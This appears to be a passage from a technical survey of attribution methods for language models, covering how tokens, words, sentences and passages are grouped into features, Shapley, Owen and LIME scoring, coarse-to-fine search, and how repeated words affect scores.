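Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five base attribution methods on four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. In one test they inserted irrelevant sentences into maths problems and measured the share of relevant sentences whose score was between half and one and a half times an equal share. CAGE beat row attribution in 17 of 20 comparisons. With a base method that replaces one sentence at a time, the measure rose from 0.24 with row attribution to 0.42 with CAGE on the smaller Llama model. With Integrated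 Gradients on the larger Llama model, it fell from 0.160 to 0.151. The measure assumes that a good explanation gives the relevant sentences roughly equal scores, but the model may not have relied on them equally.

Another test removed prompt sentences in order of their score and tracked the probability of the original output. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons across three datasets, although some margins were tiny, such as 0.184 against 0.185. This is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on a person's view of what the model should have used.

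In CAGE, the weights arriving at each generated item sum to 1, so the credit that reaches the prompt also always sums to 1. Even if a model answers largely from facts it learned in training, CAGE distributes all the credit over the prompt. It also cannot show when a sentence counted against the answer. Walker and Ewetz accept these limits because, without the normalisation, the calculation became unstable and scores grew so large along the paths that they obscured the sentences of interest.

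Other experiments also find this kind of indirect influence. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) separates the direct effect of a hint in the prompt from the effect that passes through the model's written reasoning. Part of the effect passed through the reasoning even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) add up the influence along all paths for models that reason about images. In one example, the decisive detail, an officer's cap, ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct attribution, 51st when they followed only the strongest path, and 2nd when they added up every path.

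How much this matters depends on the output being explained. The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so in the whole-span setting "French" gets credit for making "Le" likely, and the sentence about boxes gets credit for "3 × 4 = 12". *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this setting. It replaces the chosen prompt tokens with an end-of-text token, keeps the response unchanged, and divides the drop in the response's log-probability among those tokens. The response's total score reflects all of the prompt's effects on it. The omission arises when someone explains only the final answer and holds the reasoning fixed.

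Prompt-only scores also have a practical advantage, because two different outputs share one list of features. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, use this to check whether a model's explanation of its answer relies on the same prompt tokens as the answer did. On a set of commonsense questions, the average rank correlation between the answer's scores and the explanation's scores for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with a version of Integrated Gradients. They also exclude punctuation and formatting tokens from this list.

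Sometimes an analyst wants to score the generated text itself. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines "thought attribution", in which the output is the final response and the eligible features are parts of the model's earlier reasoning. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) makes both the prompt and the earlier output eligible. Its method deletes one piece at a time and measures how the log-probability of every later piece changes, which gives a table of influences between pieces. The table records direct effects because the rest of the reasoning stays in place during each deletion. Deleting the sentence about boxes, for instance, would leave "3 × 4 = 12" in the context.

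### Choices left open by the contract

Nguyen classifies CAGE as a whole-span method with generated tokens eligible. This label fits slightly awkwardly, because generated tokens in CAGE receive credit only to pass it back, and the final explanation scores the prompt alone. An analyst who uses the contract to describe such a method should list the eligible tokens and state, under the generation process, that the generated tokens only pass credit back.

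The contract also doesn't specify how to group eligible tokens. If the prompt is eligible, an explanation could have a score for each token or a score for each sentence.

It also does not specify how to count repetitions, which are common in generated text because answers often reuse words from the question. Suppose the prompt asks "Is the black dog friendly?" and the answer begins "The black dog is". In the local setting, one feature could cover both appearances of "black". In the prompt-conditioned setting, the appearance in the prompt would be eligible for that feature, but the one in the answer would be fixed. The analyst would have to merge only the appearances within the prompt, or let the method alter text it was supposed to hold fixed.

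## Words, phrases and passages as features

A language model takes tokens as input, but its users more often want to know whether a name, a sentence or a retrieved document changed the answer. To find out, an analyst combines tokens into group features and gives each one a single score. There are two ways to calculate that score, and they can give different results.

### Where tokens fail as features

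A tokenizer can split a word at a point unrelated to its meaning. If it splits "spending" into "_sp" and "ending", deleting "_sp" leaves "ending", which is a different word. The score of "_sp" then partly measures how "ending" affects the model's output.

Removing whole words can cause the same problem. Miglani and colleagues use the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include". Without "Palm", Dave lives in a Florida city called Coast. The model's training data probably never mentioned such a place, so its output may change for reasons unrelated to what "Palm" contributed.

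Long inputs also require more computation. Computing a leave-one-out score for each token in a 5,000-token prompt takes 5,000 extra model runs, and Shapley values take many more. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) reports that conventional Shapley calculations on long documents take hours.

### Two ways to score a group

Suppose a model outputs 1 if the features a, b and c are all present and 0 otherwise. By symmetry, each has a Shapley value of 1/3. An analyst wants one score for a and b together.

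The simplest way is to add the two scores, which gives 2/3 and needs no further runs of the model. The other way is to remove a and b together, as if they were one feature. This produces a new value function, known as the quotient game. If the analyst divides all the features into groups G₁, …, G_m, then for any collection Q of groups

v_P(Q) = v(the union of the groups in Q)

where P is the chosen division into groups. The quotient game never includes half a group, so the model never has to process a prompt with "ending" but no "_sp".

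In the example, the quotient game has two features, the pair {a, b} and c. The output requires both, so each scores 1/2. Merging a and b lowers the pair's score from 2/3, the sum of their separate scores, to 1/2. It also raises the score of c from 1/3 to 1/2, although c has not changed.

Other attribution scores respond differently. The Banzhaf value, for example, is similar to the Shapley value but gives equal weight to every set of the other features.

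| Type of score | a alone | Scores of a and b added | a and b as one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Leave-one-out score | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The leave-one-out scores show the largest gap, because removing either a or b reduces the output to zero. The Banzhaf values agree, but Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, point out that this agreement holds for pairs and not for larger groups. Banzhaf values also lack the efficiency property, so the three single scores here add up to 3/4 rather than to the output of 1.

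Both group scores are legitimate. Adding the token scores gives the share of the credit that went to the tokens inside a phrase. The quotient game compares whole phrases with each other, which is usually what a reader expects from a phrase-level explanation.

### How splitting a word changes its share

The same calculation works for any number of features. If the output requires n features, each has a Shapley value of 1/n. Now split one of them into k parts and suppose that the output requires all the parts. There are n + k − 1 features, each with a value of 1/(n + k − 1), so the parts have a combined share of k/(n + k − 1). Splitting has multiplied the original share by

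nk / (n + k − 1)

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, derive this factor for companies that sell training data. If a buyer pays by Shapley value, a seller can earn more by dividing a dataset among several accounts. Burnat and Davidson prove that no payment rule can both match the accounts' Shapley values exactly and remove the incentive to split. They therefore calculate payments in a quotient game whose groups are clusters of submitted data that look like copies or close variants. This catches a seller who submits the same examples from several accounts. If the seller divides a dataset into parts with nothing in common, the buyer needs other evidence, such as signs that the accounts are linked. Grouping is easier with text, since the analyst can see which tokens make up a word.

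The factor grows with the number of other features that the output requires:

| Features required before the split | One feature split into 2 | One feature split into 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 2.14 |
| 20 | 1.90 | 2.73 |

Suppose a classifier labels a text "austerity" only if it contains both "cut" and "spending". With words as features, each word gets a Shapley value of 1/2. If the features are tokens and the tokenizer splits "spending" into "_sp" and "ending", the three tokens get 1/3 each, so "spending" gets 2/3 in total and looks twice as important as "cut". The two words would get equal values if the tokenizer kept "spending" whole. Tokenizers usually keep common words whole and split rare ones, so adding up the Shapley values of a word's tokens can exaggerate the role of rare words.

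Splitting can also lower a word's share. Suppose that either "budget" or "spending" is enough for the label. As words, they again score 1/2 each. As tokens, "budget" is still enough alone, but "_sp" and "ending" are enough only together. "Budget" therefore triggers the label unless it comes last in the order, so it scores 2/3. The two pieces of "spending" score 1/6 each, or 1/3 together. An analyst can't correct for tokenization by dividing each word's total by its number of tokens, because the direction of the error depends on how the model combines the words.

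### The Owen value

The quotient game scores "spending" as a whole but not its parts. An analyst may want both scores, especially when the groups are sentences and the parts are words. The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, divides the credit among the groups and then divides each group's credit among its members.

Where the Shapley value averages over every order of arrival, the Owen value uses only the orders in which the members of each group arrive one after another, with no outsider between them. With the groups {a, b} and {c}, four of the six orders remain:

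- a, b, c: c completes the set and adds 1
- b, a, c: c adds 1
- c, a, b: b adds 1
- c, b, a: a adds 1.

The averages are 1/4 for a, 1/4 for b and 1/2 for c. The scores of a and b add up to 1/2, which is the pair's score in the quotient game. This equality holds for every value function and every division into groups. In the austerity example, "cut" scores 1/2 and the two pieces of "spending" score 1/4 each. A word's total score no longer depends on how many tokens it has.

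For feature i in group G_k, which has g members, the formula is

ψᵢ = Σ over R ⊆ M∖{k} and T ⊆ G_k∖{i} of [ |R|! (m − |R| − 1)! / m! ] × [ |T|! (g − |T| − 1)! / g! ] × [ v(U_R ∪ T ∪ {i}) − v(U_R ∪ T) ]

M is the set of all m groups, and U_R is the union of the groups in R. The first bracket is the Shapley weight between groups, and the second is the Shapley weight within the group. In every set in the formula, only the group containing i can be partly included, so there are fewer sets to evaluate. For a text with four sentences of five words each, exact Shapley values over words require evaluating 1,048,576 sets, while Owen values require 976.

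The scores depend on the groups, however. If the analyst merges b and c instead of a and b, a scores 1/2 and b scores 1/4. The Owen value is therefore a good choice when the grouping is obvious, as with the tokens of a word. Two people might reasonably divide a sentence into different phrases, and they would then get different scores for the same words.

### When a group's score equals the sum of its parts

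The gap between the two group scores comes from interactions. The interaction effect I(T) is the part of the output that appears only when all the features in T are present. The I(T) for all nonempty subsets T of a set S add up to v(S) − v(∅). In the example with a, b and c, the only nonzero effect is I({a, b, c}) = 1.

The Shapley value divides each interaction effect equally among the features involved. Take an interaction with p features inside a group and q outside it. When the analyst adds the members' scores, the group receives p/(p + q) of the effect. In the quotient game, the group counts as one feature among q + 1, so it receives 1/(q + 1), as long as the outside features stay separate. These fractions are equal if p = 1 or q = 0, so the two methods give the group different scores only when an interaction combines at least two of its members with at least one feature outside it.

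This also explains why splitting "spending" had opposite effects in the two examples. When the label requires both "cut" and "spending", the interaction among all three tokens is +1, so addition gives the larger score. When either "budget" or "spending" is enough, the interaction is −1 because having both words adds nothing, so addition gives the smaller score.

Zheng and colleagues study the same disagreement and propose another group score. They divide the output into AND interactions, which need all their members, and OR interactions, which need at least one. "Raining cats and dogs" is an example of an AND interaction, since the meaning "heavy rain" disappears if any word is missing. In "boring and disappointing", either adjective is enough to signal a bad review, which makes it an OR interaction. Their score for a group S is

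φ(S) = Σ over T ⊇ S of (|S| / |T|) × [ I_and(T) + I_or(T) ]

If a tokenizer splits "raining" into "rain" and "-ing", the idiom has five tokens, and the group {rain, -ing} gets 2/5 of the idiom's effect. The members' Shapley values add up to the group's score, φ(S), plus the members' shares of any interactions that include only part of the group. Zheng and colleagues conclude that these partial interactions cause the conflict between group scores and token scores.

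Their result explains why φ(S) can differ from the sum of the individual scores, but not why that sum can differ from the quotient game's score. When the output requires a, b and c, the only interaction contains the whole pair {a, b}, so φ({a, b}) equals the sum of the two scores, 2/3. The quotient game gives the pair 1/2.

φ(S) is also an odd measure of contribution. If a and b each add 0.5 to the output independently, φ({a, b}) is zero, although removing both costs the full 1. A single irrelevant word is enough to bring any group's score to zero. The score can even depend on how the analyst records an effect. If either of two words is enough for an output of 1, the pair scores 1 when the effect counts as an OR interaction. It scores −1 when the same output appears as two separate effects of 1 with an AND interaction of −1 to correct for the overlap. Zheng and colleagues choose between such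 descriptions with an optimisation that favours a few strong interactions.

The approach is more useful for checking whether a model treats a group of features as a unit. One of their measures, Q(S), is calculated from all interactions that involve at least one member of a group S. It is the share of their total strength that comes from interactions containing the whole group, where each interaction's strength is its absolute size multiplied by the fraction of its features that belong to S. They tested Q on networks trained to reproduce 20 functions with known interactions. It averaged 0.95 for groups that the interactions never split, 0.59 for groups that they sometimes split, and 0.01 for groups that no interaction contained whole.

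The contrast was weaker on film reviews. With the language model BERT-large, "mesmerizing performances" had a Q of 0.74, while "rivaling blair", which splits the title "Blair Witch", had a Q of 0.43. These are individual examples, and each sentence had only ten hand-picked words as features. Even ten features require a calculation over 1,024 sets.

Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, use interactions to form the groups automatically. In one of their examples, f = x₁ + 2x₂x₃, the input is (1, 1, 1) and the baseline is zero, so all three features have a Shapley value of 1. They consider this misleading, because changing x₂ or x₃ alone moves the output twice as much as changing x₁. Their method puts x₂ and x₃ in one group with a score of 2 and leaves x₁ on its own with a score of 1.

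To find the groups, the algorithm starts with one feature and compares v of all the features together to the sum of v for that feature alone and v for the rest. If the difference exceeds a threshold ε, some interaction exists, so the algorithm splits the other features in half and tests each half. It continues until it has found the individual features that interact. For n features, the running time grows as n log n, much more slowly than 2ⁿ. Features in a finished group don't interact with features outside it, so the group's score is v of that group. This score equals both the group's Shapley value in the quotient game and the sum of its members' Shapley values.

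This works well when a model is a sum of separate parts, but a language model probably isn't. If every word interacts slightly with every other word, a small ε puts the whole text into one group, whose score is just the model's output. A large ε allows separate groups, but the equality then holds only approximately.

### Units that the user defines

In Captum, an attribution library, the user decides how to group the text into features. For the prompt about Dave, Miglani and colleagues write a template with gaps for five features: the name, city, state, occupation and pronoun. The remaining words, such as "lives in", receive no score.

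The user also supplies a replacement for each feature, such as "Seattle" for "Palm Coast" and "WA" for "FL". This avoids leaving half a city name in the text, but the method may replace the city without the state, which puts Seattle in Florida. Similarly, replacing "Dave" with "Sarah" leaves a mismatched "His" in the next sentence. Captum therefore lets users tie features together with a mask, so that the city and state change at the same time and share a score. It can also draw replacements from a list, such as common first names.

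In one example, "Palm Coast" had a Shapley value of 1.08 for "golfing" and −0.88 for "hiking". "Dave" scored 0.47 for "golfing" and −0.45 for "cooking", which suggests a gender stereotype. But these scores are relative to the replacements, so a different list of names could change them.

A feature can also be a whole passage. Miglani and colleagues gave a model four sample film reviews with labels, followed by a new review to classify, and treated each sample as one feature. All four lowered the model's score for the correct answer, "Positive". The largest drop, 0.28, came from a positive sample. Someone improving the prompt can use these scores to decide which samples to remove or replace. Scores for individual words would be harder to use.

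### From passages down to words

Defining features by hand takes too long for a ten-page document. Using words as features throughout gives more precise scores than using sentences, but it takes more compute. Several systems therefore score large units first and then divide only the important ones.

Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, present one such system, MExGen. It works as follows:

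1. A language-processing tool divides the text into paragraphs, sentences and words. To find phrases, MExGen cuts each sentence's grammatical tree into pieces below a maximum length and then rejoins some of the very short ones.
2. The user can exclude units that are of no interest, such as punctuation, the question, or fixed template text.
3. MExGen scores the large units, usually sentences.
4. It divides the top-scoring sentences into phrases or words, keeps the other sentences whole, and scores this mixed list.

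Suppose an article has 20 sentences of 20 words each. Scoring it by sentence means scoring 20 units. If two sentences are then divided into words, the next round scores 58 units (the 40 words and the 18 remaining sentences). Scoring every word in the article would mean scoring 400.

MExGen offers three scoring methods, and the number of model runs each one needs grows only in proportion to the number of units. The first is the leave-one-out score. The second, L-SHAP, is a local version of the Shapley value that combines each unit only with its near neighbours. The third, C-LIME, is a version of LIME that removes only a few units at a time and uses about ten model runs per unit, whereas ordinary LIME uses thousands in total. If the model returns text without probabilities, MExGen measures how similar the new output is to the original.

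Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on summarizing news articles (XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail) and answering questions about short passages (SQuAD). They removed the highest-scoring parts of each input, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured how much the output changed. Larger numbers in the table mean that the method found more influential parts. PartitionSHAP, the default method for text in the SHAP library, forms its own clusters of tokens.

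| Dataset and model | PartitionSHAP | Leave-one-out | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, DistilBart | 10.7 | 14.1 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 20.0 | 18.4 | 21.2 | 21.3 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, DistilBart | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Flan-UL2 | 30.7 | 28.3 | 30.8 | 31.7 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 59.4 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

C-LIME beat PartitionSHAP in all five cases, though the margins on Flan-UL2 and SQuAD were small. Leave-one-out scores did worse than PartitionSHAP on both Flan-UL2 tests, so linguistic units alone do not guarantee a better explanation. C-LIME's lead also depends partly on the 20% limit, because PartitionSHAP overtakes it further along some of the curves.

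Phrase-level detail may not matter much to readers. In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found no significant preference between sentence-level explanations and those that went down to phrases. The survey used only ten articles and collected opinions, so it can't show which version would help people find an error.

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, focus on speed. Their system estimates leave-one-out scores for passages that a language model receives along with a question. The score of passage s is

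log p(answer | question, all passages) − log p(answer | question, all passages except s)

The answer stays fixed, and only the passages are eligible features. AttriBoT combines three shortcuts:

- It stores the model's intermediate results for the text before the removed passage, which saves about half the computation without changing the scores.
- It scores paragraphs, keeps the best ones, and scores sentences only within those.
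- It replaces the large model with a smaller one from the same family, either for all the scores or to discard unpromising passages before the large model scores the rest.

Scoring paragraphs before sentences reduces the amount of text the model has to process. For a text with ten paragraphs of five sentences each, scoring every sentence requires 50 runs on 49 sentences each, or 2,450 sentences in total. Scoring the paragraphs requires ten runs on 45 sentences each. If AttriBoT keeps the two highest-scoring paragraphs, scoring their sentences requires ten more runs on nine sentences each. The total is then 540 sentences, about 4.5 times fewer.

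This shortcut assumes that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, the correlation between the two was 0.97. This strongly supports using paragraphs to find important sentences, but a high correlation is easier to reach when a few passages have large scores and the rest are close to zero, which Liu and colleagues say is typical of such tasks. A high correlation also doesn't rule out large errors for particular paragraphs. If an answer requires two sentences from the same paragraph, each may score as much as the whole paragraph, so their sum would be twice the paragraph's score.

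Liu and colleagues applied AttriBoT to Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion. They used a statistical test to identify the passages with unusually high exact scores, then checked how highly AttriBoT ranked them. The combined shortcuts could make the calculation more than 300 times faster, while the rankings stayed closer to the exact ones than those of earlier methods. At that speed, explaining an answer takes about a thirtieth as long as writing it. When the smaller models were used to filter out half the passages, 90% of the important ones remained.

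These tests measure how well AttriBoT reproduces leave-one-out scores, so they can't reveal faults in those scores. If two paragraphs state the same fact, removing either one changes little, and AttriBoT may discard both before it scores any sentences.

Enouen and colleagues apply a similar search to Shapley values. Their method, TextGenSHAP, scores whole documents, then the sentences in the important documents, then the words in the important sentences. They describe the Owen value as the natural extension of the Shapley value to such hierarchies, and note that earlier work on text used it only for hierarchies that divide each unit in two. With further shortcuts, TextGenSHAP computes token-level scores in minutes and document-level scores in seconds.

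Long records of events, such as a customer's bank transactions, often have no paragraphs to serve as groups. TimeSHAP, which Bento and colleagues published in 2021, groups events by age. It works backwards from the latest event, at each step treating the recent events as one feature and all the older ones as another. Each step needs only four evaluations of v. Once the score of the older events falls below a chosen tolerance, TimeSHAP keeps them as a single feature and scores each recent event separately.

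All these searches can miss effects that cancel out. If one sentence in a paragraph supports the model's answer and another counts against it, the paragraph may score close to zero and never be divided. The same can happen with two old transactions grouped together. Ranking paragraphs by absolute score would not help, so the safest check is to divide a few low-scoring groups at random and see whether anything important appears.

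Dividing only some units can also increase their total share of the Shapley values. Suppose the output requires two sentences in full, and the system has divided one of them into eight phrases. The nine features share the credit equally, so the divided sentence gets 8/9 of it. The Owen value prevents this by keeping the phrases in one group. Leave-one-out scores of undivided sentences stay the same, because removing such a sentence leaves the same text either way.

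### How fine a division the budget allows

Smaller units make scores harder to estimate, even when time is not short. *The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) treats an explanation as a message that the analyst tries to receive through a noisy channel. Each query, one run of the model on a partly masked input, supplies a limited amount of information about which features matter.

Suppose k of d features matter and all combinations of k features are equally likely. Identifying the right combination requires log₂(d choose k) bits. If one query supplies at most C bits, T queries supply at most TC. Karakaya and Ercetin prove that when identifying the combination requires more than C bits per query, the probability of error approaches 1 as the problem grows, whatever method the analyst uses. When it requires fewer, the probability that an exhaustive search succeeds approaches 1.

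If two units of a text matter, the number of queries needed to find them grows slowly as the units get smaller. A text of 12 sentences has 66 possible pairs, so identifying the right pair takes 6.0 bits of information. If the same text is divided into 240 words, there are 28,680 pairs, and identifying the right one takes 14.8 bits. Units that are 20 times smaller therefore need about 2.5 times as many queries, if each query supplies as much information as before. It may supply less, since a single word usually affects the output less than a sentence does.

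The requirement is much stricter if the analyst wants an accurate score for every unit. If the scores lie between −B and B and the analyst needs them to within δ, the number of queries must exceed roughly

T > (d / C) × log₂(B / δ)

Now 20 times as many units require 20 times as many queries, so it makes sense to ask for a short list of important words rather than a score for every word. This also supports the coarse-to-fine approach.

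Karakaya and Ercetin illustrate the limit with a photograph of an astronaut. They simulated a model whose output is the total brightness of the face plus some random noise. They then divided the photograph into patches and tried to locate the face with 300 queries. The estimated scores correlated well with the true ones when there were far fewer than 150 patches. The correlation fell quickly beyond that and was close to zero above 300 patches.

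This result is weaker evidence than the theorem because the simulated model is a simple sum and the estimates come from linear regression, which becomes unreliable whenever there are more unknown scores than measurements. In another simulation, with 12 features of which two mattered, exhaustive search succeeded with close to the theoretical minimum number of queries, while the regressions behind LIME and SHAP needed more. So an analyst's software may fail even when the queries provide more than enough information to identify the features that matter.

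The theory also treats anything a linear explanation can't capture as random noise. Karakaya and Ercetin describe this as a worst case, which means real queries may supply more information than they calculate. They did not test text, so their numbers don't directly show how many words an analyst can score with a given budget.

Larger units also help with noise that more queries can't remove, such as variation between separately trained networks. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks*, averaged gradient scores over patches of similar pixels. The resulting maps were much more alike across networks than maps of single pixels. Averaging suits someone who wants to learn which parts of an image matter for the task in general. It is less suitable for debugging one network, because the engineer may be looking for the differences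 that averaging reduces.

### Comparing methods with different units

Removing the top five features is an unfair test when one method ranks sentences and the other ranks tokens, because five sentences contain far more text than five tokens. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore compare methods after removing the same percentage of tokens for each.

That is fairer, but the size of the units still affects the result. Suppose an article has ten sentences of ten tokens, and its summary mentions a motorway only because of the token "M54". A method that scores tokens can delete "M54" by removing 1% of the text, whereas one that scores sentences must remove 10%, even if it ranks that sentence first. Scoring sentences has the advantage when a model can guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence, because removing scattered tokens then has little effect, while removing the whole sentence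 also removes the clues.

A better test gives both methods the same units. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did this with Captum's version of LIME, which accepts user-defined units, and allowed it at least as many model runs as their own methods. Their C-LIME method still did better, so the advantage came from the scoring method. But they could run this comparison only for DistilBart on XSUM. PartitionSHAP chose its own clusters in every test, so its lower results could reflect worse units, worse scoring or both.

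Sometimes an analyst has only the finished scores and can't rerun the methods. The analyst could add up one method's token scores to compare them with another method's sentence scores, but with Shapley values the totals depend on how many tokens each sentence has. Spreading each sentence's score evenly over its tokens instead produces long runs of ties, which lower the rank correlation with any method that distinguishes between words, even when the two methods' scores agree for every sentence.

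## Repeated symbols and redundant content

The review "good cast good plot weak end" contains "good" twice. An analyst can treat these as two occurrence features, one for each appearance, or as one distinct-symbol feature, in which case the method keeps or removes both appearances together. For some models, this choice changes a word's score from 0 to 1. A similar problem arises with whole documents when two contain the same fact.

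### One word that appears twice

Suppose a review contains "good" twice, and a model returns 1 if "good" appears in the review and 0 otherwise. With occurrence features, the first "good" added raises the output by 1 and the second adds nothing. Each occurrence comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Their leave-one-out scores are both 0, because removing one "good" leaves the output at 1. If the analyst merges the two into one distinct-symbol feature, "good" scores 1 by both methods.

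When a review contains k copies of "good", each copy has a Shapley value of 1/k. With ten copies, each scores only 0.1, although "good" alone determines the output.

Other models respond to repetition differently:

| What the model returns | Shapley value of each "good" | Leave-one-out score of each "good" | Score of "good" as one feature, by either method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if "good" appears at all | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
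| the number of "good"s | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 if "good" appears at least twice | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley values are the same in the first and third rows, so an analyst can't tell from two scores of 1/2 whether one "good" would have been enough or the model needed both. The analyst can tell all three models apart by computing leave-one-out scores for each copy and for the merged feature. The score of one copy is zero in the first row, half the merged score in the second, and equal to the merged score in the third.

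If a model ignores word order, symmetry gives every copy of a word the same Shapley value. Occurrence features, which treat each copy separately, then take more computation and only repeat the same value k times for a word that appears k times. They are more useful when the model reads the words in order, since the "good" in "no good" may lower a score that the "good" in "good cast" raises.

Repetition can also change the scores of other words. Suppose the model returns 1 only if both "good" and "plot" appear. With distinct-symbol features, each scores 1/2. With occurrence features and two copies of "good", "plot" completes the pair unless it is added before both copies, so it scores 2/3 and each "good" scores 1/6. With k copies of "good", "plot" scores k/(k + 1) and the copies together score 1/(k + 1), so repeating "good" lowers its total credit even though the model's output stays the same.

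Merging requires a rule for which symbols count as the same. Many tokenizers have different tokens for "Good" at the start of a text and "good" after a space, so merging identical tokens would not merge these. It would, however, merge the " Kr" tokens from the unrelated words "Krusty" and "Krab". Merging identical words instead keeps "Krusty" and "Krab" separate, and also ignoring capital letters merges "Good" with "good".

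### Repeated words in LIME

For text, LIME uses distinct-symbol features by default. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe this default and derive the scores it gives to some simple models. For a text with d distinct words, LIME works as follows:

1. It draws a number s from 1 to d, all equally likely.
2. It chooses s of the distinct words at random and deletes every appearance of each.
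3. It gives the shortened text the weight exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²)), where ν is a bandwidth that the user can set. The default is 0.25.
4. After collecting 5,000 such texts, it fits a weighted linear function to the model's outputs. The inputs to this function record which of the distinct words are present.

These steps do not depend on the number of copies. Suppose LIME draws s = 2 for the running example. Deleting "good" and "weak" leaves three words, whereas deleting "cast" and "weak" leaves four. Both texts get a weight of 0.67 because LIME has removed two of the five distinct words from each.

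Repetition can therefore affect a word's coefficient only through the model's output. For a model that checks whether "good" is present, Mardaoui and Garreau prove that "good" gets a coefficient of 1 and every other word gets 0, however often "good" appears. If the model checks whether several words are all present, those words get the same coefficient, regardless of how often each appears.

Repetition does matter for a linear model that uses TF-IDF, a common way to turn a text into numbers. TF-IDF gives each distinct word j the value

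φⱼ = mⱼrⱼ / √(Σ over all words i of mᵢ²rᵢ²)

where mⱼ is the number of times the word appears in the text and rⱼ is larger for words that appear in fewer documents. If the model multiplies each φⱼ by a coefficient λⱼ and adds up the results, LIME's score for word j is approximately 1.36 × λⱼ × φⱼ. The score depends on the number of copies because φⱼ does.

This dependence isn't proportional. If all the words in the review are equally common, "good" has a TF-IDF value of 2/√8 = 0.71, and the other words have 0.35 each. With only one "good", all five words would have 0.45, so the second copy raises the value of "good" by 58% and lowers the others. With ten copies, "good" would reach 0.98, and further copies could add almost nothing.

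The factor of 1.36 comes from an approximation that treats all the shortened texts as equally important and assumes that no word dominates the text. The approximation would be unreliable for a six-word review, but in an experiment on a text with 29 distinct words, LIME's scores at the default settings closely matched its prediction.

The general theory shows that LIME's scores converge as the number of samples grows, but the number it requires increases with the ninth power of d and is far above the default of 5,000. The bandwidth ν can also change a score's sign. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the word "came" had a negative score at ν = 0.1 and a positive score above ν = 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose ν.

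### Scoring each position separately

LIME's "bow" (bag of words) setting is on by default. Turning it off makes each word position a separate feature. LIME then also replaces removed words with a placeholder instead of deleting them, so the setting changes both the features and the removal rule. The documentation recommends turning it off only for classifiers that use word order. A TF-IDF classifier uses only the number of times each word appears, so the default suits it. For a transformer, separate positions can show that the same word had different effects in two places.

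Separate positions have a drawback when copies are redundant. Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas also apply to positions, because LIME samples them in the same way. For a long text with equal weights on all the altered copies, they imply that a model that checks for "good" gives each of k copies a score of

6 / ((k + 1)(k + 2))

| Copies of "good" | Shapley value of each | LIME score of each | LIME scores added up |
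|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The Shapley values always add up to 1 because of the efficiency property, but LIME scores need not. When a text contains ten "good"s, random deletions rarely remove them all, so the output hardly varies and the fitted line is nearly flat. LIME's default weights lower the scores of redundant copies further by giving texts with few deletions more influence on the fit.

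Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, found that repetition has a more abrupt effect on Anchors, a method that returns a short list of words instead of scores. The listed words are enough to preserve the prediction in at least 95% of randomly altered texts. To alter a text, Anchors keeps the listed words and replaces each remaining word with a placeholder half the time, with each occurrence of a repeated word treated separately.

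Their example is a model that returns 1 if a review contains both "very" and "good". When "very" appeared four times, Anchors returned both words. When it appeared five times, Anchors returned only "good", although the model still required "very". This happens because of the 95% threshold. If Anchors keeps only "good", the probability that at least one of four "very"s remains is 1 − (1/2)⁴ = 93.75%, which is below the threshold. With five, it is 96.9%, so the explanation meets the threshold without "very".

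Lopardo and Garreau consider this undesirable, especially because the user doesn't control the threshold at which it happens. The explanation with five copies is accurate in a narrow sense, since random deletions leave the prediction unchanged. But a reader would probably conclude that the model ignored "very". By default, LIME gives "very" and "good" equal scores in both reviews.

### Identical tokens in a transformer

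Transformers average information across tokens, which makes their response to repetition hard to describe with one score per token. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where a text is one token repeated k times.

If an input is one symbol repeated k times and the model has no information about position, the same vector represents every copy. Attention weights add up to 1, so the weighted average of these identical vectors is that same vector, whatever k is. The rest of the layer and every later layer therefore receive the same input for any k, so the model's output can't depend on k.

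An additive model instead starts from a constant and adds a fixed amount for each token, so ten copies of "good" move the output ten times as far as one. Leemann and colleagues prove that a transformer without position information can't represent any additive model, apart from models that always return the same output or depend only on the first token. The proof still works if the amount a token adds depends on its position.

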